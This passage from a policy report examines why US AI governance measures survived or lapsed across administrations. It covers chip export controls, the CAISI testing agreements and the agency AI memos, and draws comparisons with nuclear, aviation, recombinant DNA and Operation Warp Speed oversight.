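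The rule nevertheless stayed on the books for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren formally asked GAO to rule on the legal status of the press release announcing the change.

BIS finally removed most of Biden's rule on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but exempts many American-owned buyers. It also restricts data centers anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Trump administration had dropped Biden's rule as too burdensome, then took a year and a half to produce narrower restrictions that address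 some of the same concerns.

The diffusion rule might have lasted longer if the Biden administration had issued it earlier. Companies had been complying with Biden's first controls on chip sales to China, from October 2022, for more than two years when Trump took office, and he used them as a starting point instead of scrapping them. But those controls targeted a rival that both parties distrust, while the diffusion rule also limited sales to friendly countries. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and US allies. An extra year would have given companies time to adapt and perhaps given BIS time to fix the rule's worst parts, but the caps would still have been unpopular in the countries that faced them.

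The November rule also deletes the export category for model weights, which was written for the kind of model that worried officials in 2026. BIS wasn't enforcing it in June, when Commerce took Anthropic's models offline with a letter based on much older regulations. The category might not have applied to that case, since it covered the weights and Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet. But if BIS had spent the previous year applying and correcting it, Commerce might have had a better rule to use.

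### Chip sales to China since 2025

Policy on selling AI chips to China has changed repeatedly under one president:

- April 2025: The administration halts sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to stay within the existing limits.
- July 2025: It tells Nvidia that shipments can resume, three months after the halt, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales.
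- September 30, 2025: BIS publishes a rule extending its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. It suspends the rule about six weeks later.
- December 2025: After a summit with President Xi, Trump says that Nvidia can sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip, if 25% of the proceeds go to the US government.
- January 15, 2026: BIS turns that announcement into a regulation, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now judge applications case by case.
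- November 2026: BIS tightens the rules on third countries and remote access, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping these chips to China.

A House committee found that the US approved sales of 879,000 AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

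Part of the explanation is that Beijing had changed its own policy and was restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) relays a report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending China's permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended in October, which would be about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each.

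There are serious arguments both for and against selling AI chips to China, but either strategy needs consistency. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips and discourage them from developing their own. Opponents want to deny China the computing power to build frontier models. A Chinese company that lost its supply in April and regained it in July has a strong reason to look for a domestic supplier, whatever the US government decides next. A ban also does little to hold China back if buyers expect to get a better chip a few months later.

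The chips were part of a wider negotiation with Xi, and a president can't trade away something he has promised never to change. That may also explain why BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year during the truce, then extended the suspension by two months, until January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). But companies can learn little about what the government considers dangerous from a security rule that officials may suspend for trade reasons.

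Some of the instability came from inside the administration. According to Axios, which interviewed six high-level sources, Trump approved action in May, August and November 2026 against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler resisted, and nothing happened after the first two decisions. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war. His spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick in one of the meetings and would not immediately comment on the rest. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

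The third decision did produce a rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to that month's Nvidia scandal over suspected smuggling. In an unusual press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS will still have to answer companies' questions, process licenses and punish violations, so its lack of enthusiasm could matter more than the rule's wording.

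As of early December, H200 sales to approved Chinese buyers were still legal with a license, though Nvidia had no plans to ship more. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in late November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). The public can comment on the new rule until January 19, 2027, so it may change again.

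### When the official leaves

Within three months of David Sacks's departure from the White House, the administration had turned to testing new models. The earlier hands-off policy may have depended on him, but Anthropic announced Mythos after he left and before the policy changed, and a model with such hacking skills might have changed it even if he had stayed. Sacks also kept enough influence after leaving to get the May signing called off.

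The testing institute kept its staff, its tests and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. By contrast, nobody took over Sacks's role.

The dispute over smuggled chips suggests that a policy can also depend on an official who stays in office. If Axios' sources are right, Commerce Secretary Lutnick held up a presidential decision for months because he disagreed with it. His successor might carry out the same instruction in a week, or might agree with him and let enforcement of the November rule lapse. Companies that want to know how strict the rule will be therefore have to track who holds a few government posts.

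### What survived

Several parts of Biden's policy outlasted him, usually with a new name or a narrower purpose.

| | Under Biden | Under Trump | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI | More work on standards, security and foreign models |
| Testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Wider coverage |
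| Rules for agencies' own AI | A 2024 budget office memo | A 2025 memo | Fewer protections for the people affected |
| Federal work on AI and hacking | Tasks in Executive Order 14110 | Tasks in Executive Order 14409 | Companies are asked to share what they once had to report |

When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, Lutnick said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In *AI governance at a crossroads*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye accused the old institute of being dominated by "woke ideologies" but praised the administration for keeping it. He also noted that its job had grown to include evaluating foreign systems as well as American ones.

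Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a hearing that the institute had kept "many of the same functions" and that each administration shouldn't have to start a new agency. MeriTalk reports that science adviser Michael Kratsios agreed that continuity was needed, though he wanted the center to focus on standards. Both supported making the center permanent by law.

The agreements also kept producing results. In September 2025, eight months after the change of president, OpenAI described how CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company then fixed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original agreements, made before Trump returned to office, didn't require the government to tell the public anything and didn't include every frontier lab.

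The rules for agencies' own use of AI show most clearly what a new administration keeps and what it drops. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin 2026) compares the Biden and Trump memos that set these rules. Under both, an agency that uses AI for a decision with serious consequences, such as one about someone's benefits, must assess the system's likely effects, test it in advance, get an independent review and train the staff who oversee it. Trump's memo adds a requirement that a named person sign to accept the risk. But it drops people's right to opt out and have a human decide instead, encourages agencies to consult people instead of requiring them to notify the public, and exempts small pilot projects from much of the process. Agencies must still offer appeals, but they no longer have to look for discrimination as actively.

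A rule can stay in force without agencies following it. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal AI policies. Nearly half of agencies had failed to publish the required lists of their AI systems. Trump had introduced that requirement in a December 2020 order, and Biden kept it. Congress put it into law in 2022, and agencies still have to produce the lists.

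The Congressional Research Service finds that some tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 resemble tasks in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. Biden's order, for instance, had the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security test AI tools for finding flaws in government software, and Trump's order expands such tools. Both orders also tried to bring more technical staff into government.

### Why voluntary agreements outlived a binding rule

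These policies haven't lasted in the order that the usual ranking of legal instruments would suggest. An agency rule should be much harder to undo than a voluntary agreement, yet the diffusion rule never took practical effect, and the agreements of August 2024 have lasted more than two years. The ranking is based on how hard a policy is to cancel, which affects how long it lasts only if somebody wants to cancel it.

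The agreements survived partly because they were useful to the new administration. Officials who cared most about competition with China could use the institute to examine DeepSeek's models, and after Mythos they needed people who knew how to test AI models' hacking skills. The companies also had reason to want the agreements, since an outside test can find a flaw before an attacker does. The diffusion rule had few such supporters. Nvidia lost potential sales under it, and the buyers who might have benefited from a clear licensing system hadn't yet used it.

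The institute also had a legal advantage. Commerce had set it up within NIST to help carry out Biden's order, but the order itself didn't create it, so revoking the order didn't close it. Trump's officials would have had to decide separately to shut it down, and they had time to see how it was useful.

The policies that survived mostly required little of companies. Those that disappeared included the duty to report, the license requirements for friendly countries, and the opt-out right, all of which burdened someone who had reason to complain. If a future danger requires a company to do something expensive, the survival of a voluntary testing program is weak evidence that the requirement would last.

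### What research says about orders and agencies

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower studied executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 and found that a president is more likely to revoke an order if he is ideologically distant from the president who signed it. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 largely fits this pattern, since the next president came from the other party and had campaigned against the order.

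But many orders last for decades. Bill Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 lets the White House review important regulations before agencies issue them. BIS was still applying it in November 2026, when it classified its extension of the affiliates rule as "not significant". The order has survived five later presidencies, largely because it gives every president more control over the agencies. An order is more likely to last if it helps whoever is president than if it commits the government to one side's view of AI.

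Agencies are less permanent than their reputation suggests. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62% of agencies created from 1946 to 1997 had ended by the end of that period, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) had reported a much higher survival rate, with 148 of the 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 still there in 1973. However, Kaufman's method missed every agency that was both created and abolished between those two dates.

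That 62% accumulated over half a century, so it isn't the chance that an agency dies at the next election. If the government had created agencies at a steady rate and the risk never varied, the annual risk would be roughly 5%, and an agency would have about an 86% chance of surviving its first three years. CAISI's survival so far is therefore unsurprising on average, though it did get through a change of party, when agencies are most at risk.

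These studies can only suggest what will happen to Executive Order 14409 in January 2029. A Democratic successor would be more likely to revoke it than a Republican one. But presidents of both parties have now ordered federal work on AI and hacking, so a new president could cancel the order and assign much of the same work in a new one. The secret testing framework is more vulnerable, because a successor's allies outside government have never seen it and so can't argue for keeping it.

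### When reversal becomes a cost

Elections are supposed to change policy. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump repealed it on his first day in office. Critics who call this a failure of governance need to explain why a president should be able to bind the next one to a policy that voters had a chance to reject. The case for allowing reversals is even stronger for the diffusion rule, because the Biden administration issued it after losing the election and left its enforcement to the next administration.

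Reversing a policy within a term can also be a sign of learning. The administration turned toward testing after Mythos, and it would have deserved more criticism for ignoring the new evidence than for changing course. Some of the reporting duties Biden imposed might have needed a similar revision by now, since they depended on a set amount of computing power.

The argument from elections doesn't cover every policy reversal. The government banned the H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, without an election in between and without publishing a new assessment of the chip's dangers. A company that loses money on such a change can't attribute the change to voters or work out what evidence would prevent the next one.

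Reversals also do more harm when the government removes a policy without deciding what should replace it. President Trump had every right to reject Biden's diffusion rule, but his administration left it formally in force for 18 months while telling officials to ignore it, so companies had neither Biden's policy nor one from Trump. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that had already rented computing power to Chinese companies. Those that were providing large amounts have 90 days after the rule takes effect to get a license. Some of them may have signed long contracts when the government's position was unclear.

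When a new president takes office, the losses that are hardest to justify are those of knowledge and staff. The president may want a different threshold, or none, but has nothing to gain from losing old test results or the people who know how to repeat the tests. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI policy should be "somewhat user-agnostic", meaning that it should still work when people with different aims take over, but concedes that spreading authority beyond the executive branch could slow down a future administration with good ideas.

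The harm from interrupting a policy also depends on how long the work takes. If a president halts a series of hacking tests and his successor restarts it four years later, the new testers can measure the latest model, but they can't test earlier models under the conditions of their release. It would then be harder to tell whether a jump in ability was sudden or had been building for years. Biden's pilot survey, which covered models at the frontier in 2024, could have started a continuous record of model abilities, but nobody outside the government knows whether the officials who review models today have seen the answers.

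## How did oversight last, or fail, for earlier technologies?

Federal AI policy is too new to show what keeps oversight going for decades, but the government has supervised other technologies for much longer. Congress created permanent regulators for nuclear power and aviation. A research agency attached safety guidelines to its grants for genetic engineering, without a new law. In 2020, the first Trump administration set up a temporary team to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

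### Nuclear power under the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a government monopoly under a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress oversaw the AEC through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both chambers and handled all nuclear bills. A 1954 act let private companies build reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, attributes this change less to a need for electricity than to fear of losing the lead to the Soviet Union or Britain. One commissioner warned of a "nuclear power race".

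The 1954 act made the AEC responsible for making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. These responsibilities conflicted within two years. In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told it privately that they had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The AEC then refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor, and in August it granted a conditional permit by three votes to one.

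The commissioners cared about safety and expected the utilities to answer the experts' questions during construction, before the reactor could start. But Walker and Wellock write that AEC officials found it easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in this reactor and some of its fuel melted, though very little radiation escaped.

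The dispute angered the Joint Committee, partly because the AEC had offered to share the experts' report with it only if the report stayed secret. In 1957, Congress gave the expert committee a permanent legal basis, made its reports on license applications public, and required a public hearing on every application. The AEC opposed these changes but accepted them because the same bill provided $500 million in government insurance for reactor accidents. The Joint Committee's staff had also considered a separate safety agency but advised against it, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work, a problem CAISI also has.

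The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) lasted 28 years. No single accident ended it, but by the early 1970s it had lost much of the public's trust. In 1971, a federal court ruled that the agency's interpretation of a new environmental law made a "mockery" of the law. The AEC also announced plans to store nuclear waste in an old Kansas salt mine before studying the site properly, and had to abandon them. Its hearings on emergency cooling systems ran for 135 days and revealed that its own experts disagreed. Critics said the agency could not be trusted to regulate reactors while also promoting them.

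Congress finally split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, partly because President Nixon, after the Arab oil embargo, wanted an agency that could license reactors faster. According to a congressional report held by the Ford Library Museum, the bill was meant to bring scattered energy research together and to "upgrade the regulation of nuclear power". President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Another agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over the development of nuclear power.

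### The NRC's fifty years of independence

The split made it harder for officials who wanted more reactors to overrule the safety staff, but it didn't improve anyone's understanding of the risks. In 1975, the NRC published a study that compared reactor accidents with fires, dam failures and plane crashes and found the risk from reactors very small. Critics thought the study had missed many of the ways an accident could start, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary.

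Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. Regulators and the industry had worried mostly about a break in a large pipe. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and passed on the warning.

Very little radiation escaped in the Three Mile Island accident, but about 144,000 people left the area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site, tightened operator training and opened an office to study data from working reactors. According to ProPublica, the country hasn't had a serious nuclear incident since, and many experts credit strict regulation and a strong safety culture.

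But licensing became very slow. The owners of the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts applied for a construction permit in 1956 and had an operating license by 1960. For the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, the same steps took from 1973 to 1990. Yankee Rowe cost about $39 million, and Seabrook cost more than $6 billion. The NRC wasn't solely to blame, since Seabrook was more than six times as powerful and Massachusetts refused to help plan for an evacuation. Still, a regulator can prevent accidents while making a useful technology too expensive to build.

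That complaint is the basis of the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14300* (May 2025), which accuses the NRC of guarding against "the most remote risks" and ignoring the drawbacks of having fewer reactors. The order directed the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, cut staff, and decide on applications for new reactors within a separate 18-month limit. An earlier order had already required the White House to review the NRC's significant draft rules.

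On June 13, 2025, President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Washington Examiner reported that no president had fired an NRC commissioner before (*Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). Hanson said Trump had acted "without cause" (Los Angeles Times, *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety*, 2025). A White House spokeswoman said organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Whether a president may do this depends on Supreme Court rulings about independent agencies.

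The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has changed a lot since then. In May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added only 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). ProPublica found that the losses were heaviest among reactor and material safety staff and among employees with at least ten years' experience. It also obtained records of a meeting at which Seth Cohen, a lawyer who entered government through Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, told Energy Department officials to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

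Supporters of the changes have a reasonable case for faster licensing. In 2024, President Biden also signed a law directing the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The agency wrote many of its rules for very large reactors, and some, such as those on fence height, make little sense for a small underground reactor. The NRC's current chairman, Ho Nieh, says that growing demand for electricity requires quicker decisions. He has also defended the agency's autonomy, and the title of Acharya (2026), *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, comes from that defense.

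Presidential control hasn't always made the NRC faster, though. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025. The draft went to the White House for review in July and was still there the following February. If the NRC and the White House reviewers can't agree on a rule, the president decides. Because the review happens before the public sees a draft, outsiders can't tell which changes came from engineers and which from political staff.

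The number of rules being rewritten makes it hard to judge the effect on safety. Two senior Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, counted 27 rulemakings in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. A final NRC rule lets companies rely on the Energy Department's or the Pentagon's earlier authorization of the same design. This avoids repeating good work, but it gives the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, more influence over nuclear safety, something Congress tried to prevent in 1974.

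The expert committee from the 1956 dispute has survived because Congress put it into law, so Trump's order could only shrink it to the minimum the statute requires. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a November rule that focuses the committee's reviews on new designs and major safety issues, a change its chairman supports. Congress could go further, and Patteson's *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (2026) described Democrats' objections to a bill on the subject in July. The statute hasn't stopped the president from changing the commission that the committee advises.

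### Aviation and its separate accident investigator

On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. In April 1958, an airliner and an Air Force jet collided near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. A month later, another airliner hit a military jet over Maryland. The Commerce Department's aviation office directed civilian traffic but had no control over military flights, and neither side could reliably see the other's planes.

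The day after the Maryland collision, Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill to create a single aviation agency. President Eisenhower signed it about three months later, on August 23. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) control over civilian and military use of the airspace, and the power to write safety rules and certify aircraft. Congress can evidently move quickly when a danger is visible and the remedy is clear, although the Grand Canyon collision alone hadn't been enough.

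Congress left accident investigations with a separate board because it didn't want the FAA to judge accidents that its own controllers or rules might have helped cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over the work in 1967 and left the Transportation Department in 1975 so that it wouldn't answer to a regulator. The NTSB investigates accidents, publishes its findings and makes recommendations, but it can't order anyone to follow them. The Transportation Department must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation it receives from the board.

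Two accidents in the 1970s show why both investigators and binding orders matter. In June 1972, a cargo door came off a DC-10 airliner over Canada, and the crew barely managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, and FAA staff prepared a mandatory order. *Destination Disaster* (1976), by Paul Eddy, Elaine Potter and Bruce Page, recounts that the head of the FAA instead agreed by phone with the manufacturer's president that the company would fix the doors voluntarily. In March 1974, the door of another DC-10 failed near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died. The factory's records for that plane wrongly showed that workers had made the fix.

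A mandatory order might not have caught a false record, but it would have made clear to every airline that the fix was urgent and given inspectors a legal reason to check. The phone call did neither, and few people outside the FAA and the company knew what the two men had agreed.

Aviation also has an unusually good way of collecting reports of safety problems. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misunderstanding the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The FAA then set up a reporting program, but pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took it over. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The FAA normally waives penalties for pilots who report an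 unintentional violation within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating some AI labs, which gives labs a similar reason to hold back incident reports. A body with no power to punish them could collect the reports and circulate the technical lessons, as NASA does in aviation. A company's identity would be harder to hide than a pilot's, because there are few frontier labs, but a limited promise of protection from penalties could still help.

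Commercial flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that passengers worldwide had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying per flight boarded in 1968–1977. By 2018–2022, the risk had fallen about 39-fold, to 1 in 13.7 million. Better engines, navigation and training explain much of the change, and the figures cover many countries, so the FAA isn't responsible for all of it. But regulators and investigators helped spread many of those improvements.

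US airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. Then an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB reported in March 2025 that helicopters and airliners had come within about a mile of each other near the airport, at nearly the same height, 15,214 times in just over three years. The FAA had access to the data but hadn't recognized the pattern. Congress had created the agency in 1958 largely to keep civilian and military aircraft apart, so even a long-lived organization can miss the kind of problem it was created to prevent.

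### Boeing employees as FAA inspectors

The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it has long let manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf. The sociologist John Downer argues in *Trust and technology* (2010) that regulators of very complex machines end up judging the people who build them, because only those people fully understand the design. That can work well if the regulator knows the engineers and the engineers can safely report problems to it.

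The FAA used to appoint many of these employees individually, but since 2009 Boeing has chosen and managed them itself under an FAA program. By the late 2010s, Boeing had roughly 1,500 people in the program, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure at work.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, describes how this arrangement failed. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down if an external sensor showed that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single bad reading could trigger it. During testing, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave the software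 out of the pilots' manual.

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing another 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and European regulators followed. On March 13, Trump announced that the United States would ground it too.

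The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over who could approve work on its behalf and barred managers from interfering with those people. Oversight did improve, but only after two deadly crashes, and the FAA already had enough information to act after the first.

The White House Accord also leaves much of the checking to the companies and the auditors they hire. Airlines and manufacturers had used delegation for decades while flying became much safer, so the 737 MAX mainly shows that the details of delegation matter. The public could face the same sort of failure if the AI auditors depend on a lab for their income, or if the lab can make a model more capable after the audit without telling anyone. The government would also need more people to oversee the auditors than the FAA had for Boeing.

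### Genetic engineering without a new law

The early history of genetic engineering is the strongest evidence that oversight can work without a new statute. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people, though nobody knew how likely this was.

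In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone the most worrying experiments with recombinant DNA. As far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, they recommended more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and they thought nobody should do the most dangerous experiments yet.

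The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, had held a public hearing on a draft, and he published the reasons for his decisions with the final text. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security and made each university form a safety committee. NIH could cut off grants to scientists who broke the rules.

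The guidelines legally bound only NIH-funded work, though other federal agencies soon adopted them. Private companies could ignore them, but most said they would follow them. In 1980, NIH added a procedure for companies to register their projects voluntarily while protecting their trade secrets. The drug company Eli Lilly, for example, sought approval to grow bacteria that made human insulin in larger batches than the guidelines normally allowed.

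Companies had several reasons to follow the NIH guidelines. They hired from universities where scientists already used them, and a company that ignored them would have been in a weak position if an accident led to a lawsuit. Companies also faced a credible threat of legislation. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, although none passed. Some local governments did act, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, which made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city in February 1977. So even this case wasn't purely voluntary.

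Scientists sometimes broke the guidelines. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used a DNA carrier that NIH hadn't yet certified in insulin research. They destroyed the material and repeated the work, but the incident led to a Senate hearing. NIH could also punish violations. In 1980, Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with altered genes without the approval he needed, and he lost several of his federal grants.

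NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence came in. At a meeting in 1977, disease experts concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with added genes. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. They found that the viral DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. The first major revision came in December 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments with the standard strain needed only ordinary precautions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved human insulin from engineered bacteria in October 1982.

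The NIH guidelines have been revised many times and are still in force after 50 years. They have lasted under presidents of both parties, partly because NIH could change the content without replacing the process. That flexibility is a good answer to Scott Kupor's worry that rules for a fast-changing technology will be obsolete almost at once. The NIH process was also open, unlike the White House's AI testing framework. Officials published drafts, reasons and proposed changes.

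The lack of a known epidemic is limited evidence that the oversight worked, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than people feared. NIH both promoted and regulated genetic research, as the AEC had done with reactors, and nobody can tell how it would have acted if the experiments with mice had gone badly. Susan Wright, a historian of science, argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the scientists kept control partly by limiting the discussion to laboratory accidents. Participants at Asilomar paid little attention to biological weapons, while the Soviet Union was starting a secret program to build them with the same techniques.

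The biggest difference from AI is that NIH's influence came from federal grants, which most leading researchers needed in the 1970s. Frontier AI labs get their money from investors and customers. Federal contracts give officials some leverage, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how easily they can use it for something other than safety. An AI version of the NIH guidelines would probably depend more on insurers, large customers and a credible threat of legislation.

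### Operation Warp Speed

The first Trump administration's most successful temporary organization was Operation Warp Speed. Trump announced it on May 15, 2020, with the goal of having 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, led the scientific side, and General Gustave Perna ran the logistics. They used the existing powers of the health department and the Pentagon, and emergency money from Congress.

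In *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020), Slaoui and his colleague Matthew Hepburn explained how they planned to save years. They backed several vaccines that used different technologies, in case some failed. The government also paid companies to build factories and produce doses before the trials had finished. Taxpayers would lose the money spent on any vaccine that failed, but doses of any that worked would be ready. Officials used the Defense Production Act to help manufacturers get scarce supplies ahead of other customers.

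The FDA authorized vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna in December 2020, seven months after the administration announced Operation Warp Speed, whereas earlier vaccines had typically taken years to develop. Pfizer paid for its own development, though it had a contract to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion. The production goal was too ambitious, and GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January, roughly a fifth of the original target. Even so, the program was an extraordinary achievement, and it's the best evidence for defenders of a style in which a president picks a few capable people, gives them money and removes obstacles.

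Warp Speed also shows that unconventional hiring can work. Slaoui came from industry and served as a contractor, which let him keep his GSK shares when ordinary ethics rules might have forced him to sell them. Critics reasonably objected, but he had knowledge that few career officials had, and someone else judged whether the vaccines were safe.

That job stayed with the FDA, which answered to the same president but had its own staff, statute and established procedures. In June 2020, the agency said a vaccine should prevent disease or reduce its severity in at least 50% of people who got it. In October, it asked for at least two months of safety data on at least half the participants in the main trials. The White House had held up this guidance for about two weeks, and Trump publicly complained about it because it made authorization before the election very unlikely, but the FDA kept the standard.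 Without a separate regulator, the team that had promised the vaccine would also have decided whether it was good enough.

Warp Speed isn't evidence that a temporary team can carry out oversight, because its main job was to produce vaccines. It had a clear end point that the companies also wanted to reach, whereas oversight of AI is ongoing and sometimes requires a regulator to stop a company from doing what it wants. After the vaccines were released, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention monitored them for rare side effects, using systems they already had.

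The Biden administration kept much of Operation Warp Speed in 2021 under a new name, along with its chief operating officer, General Gustave Perna, and its vaccine contracts. The Pentagon handed its remaining responsibilities to the health department by the end of that year. The transfer was fairly smooth for a program so closely tied to one president. The new administration needed the vaccines, and a permanent department was ready to take over.

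A team like Warp Speed could do a lot for AI oversight if it had something specific to build. For example, the president could give it a year and a few hundred million dollars to set up secure computers and a large stock of hacking and biology tests, then hand them to CAISI. The SI Force is like Warp Speed mainly in that it's temporary. It has no money of its own and only has to deliver a set of recommendations.

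### The five tests and the limits of comparison

The scores below are judgments about each arrangement's whole record. The NRC's scores cover only the years before 2025, because it is too early to tell how the recent changes will affect safety.

| Case | Measure the risk | Decide by a known process | Act in time | Follow up after release | Learn from incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
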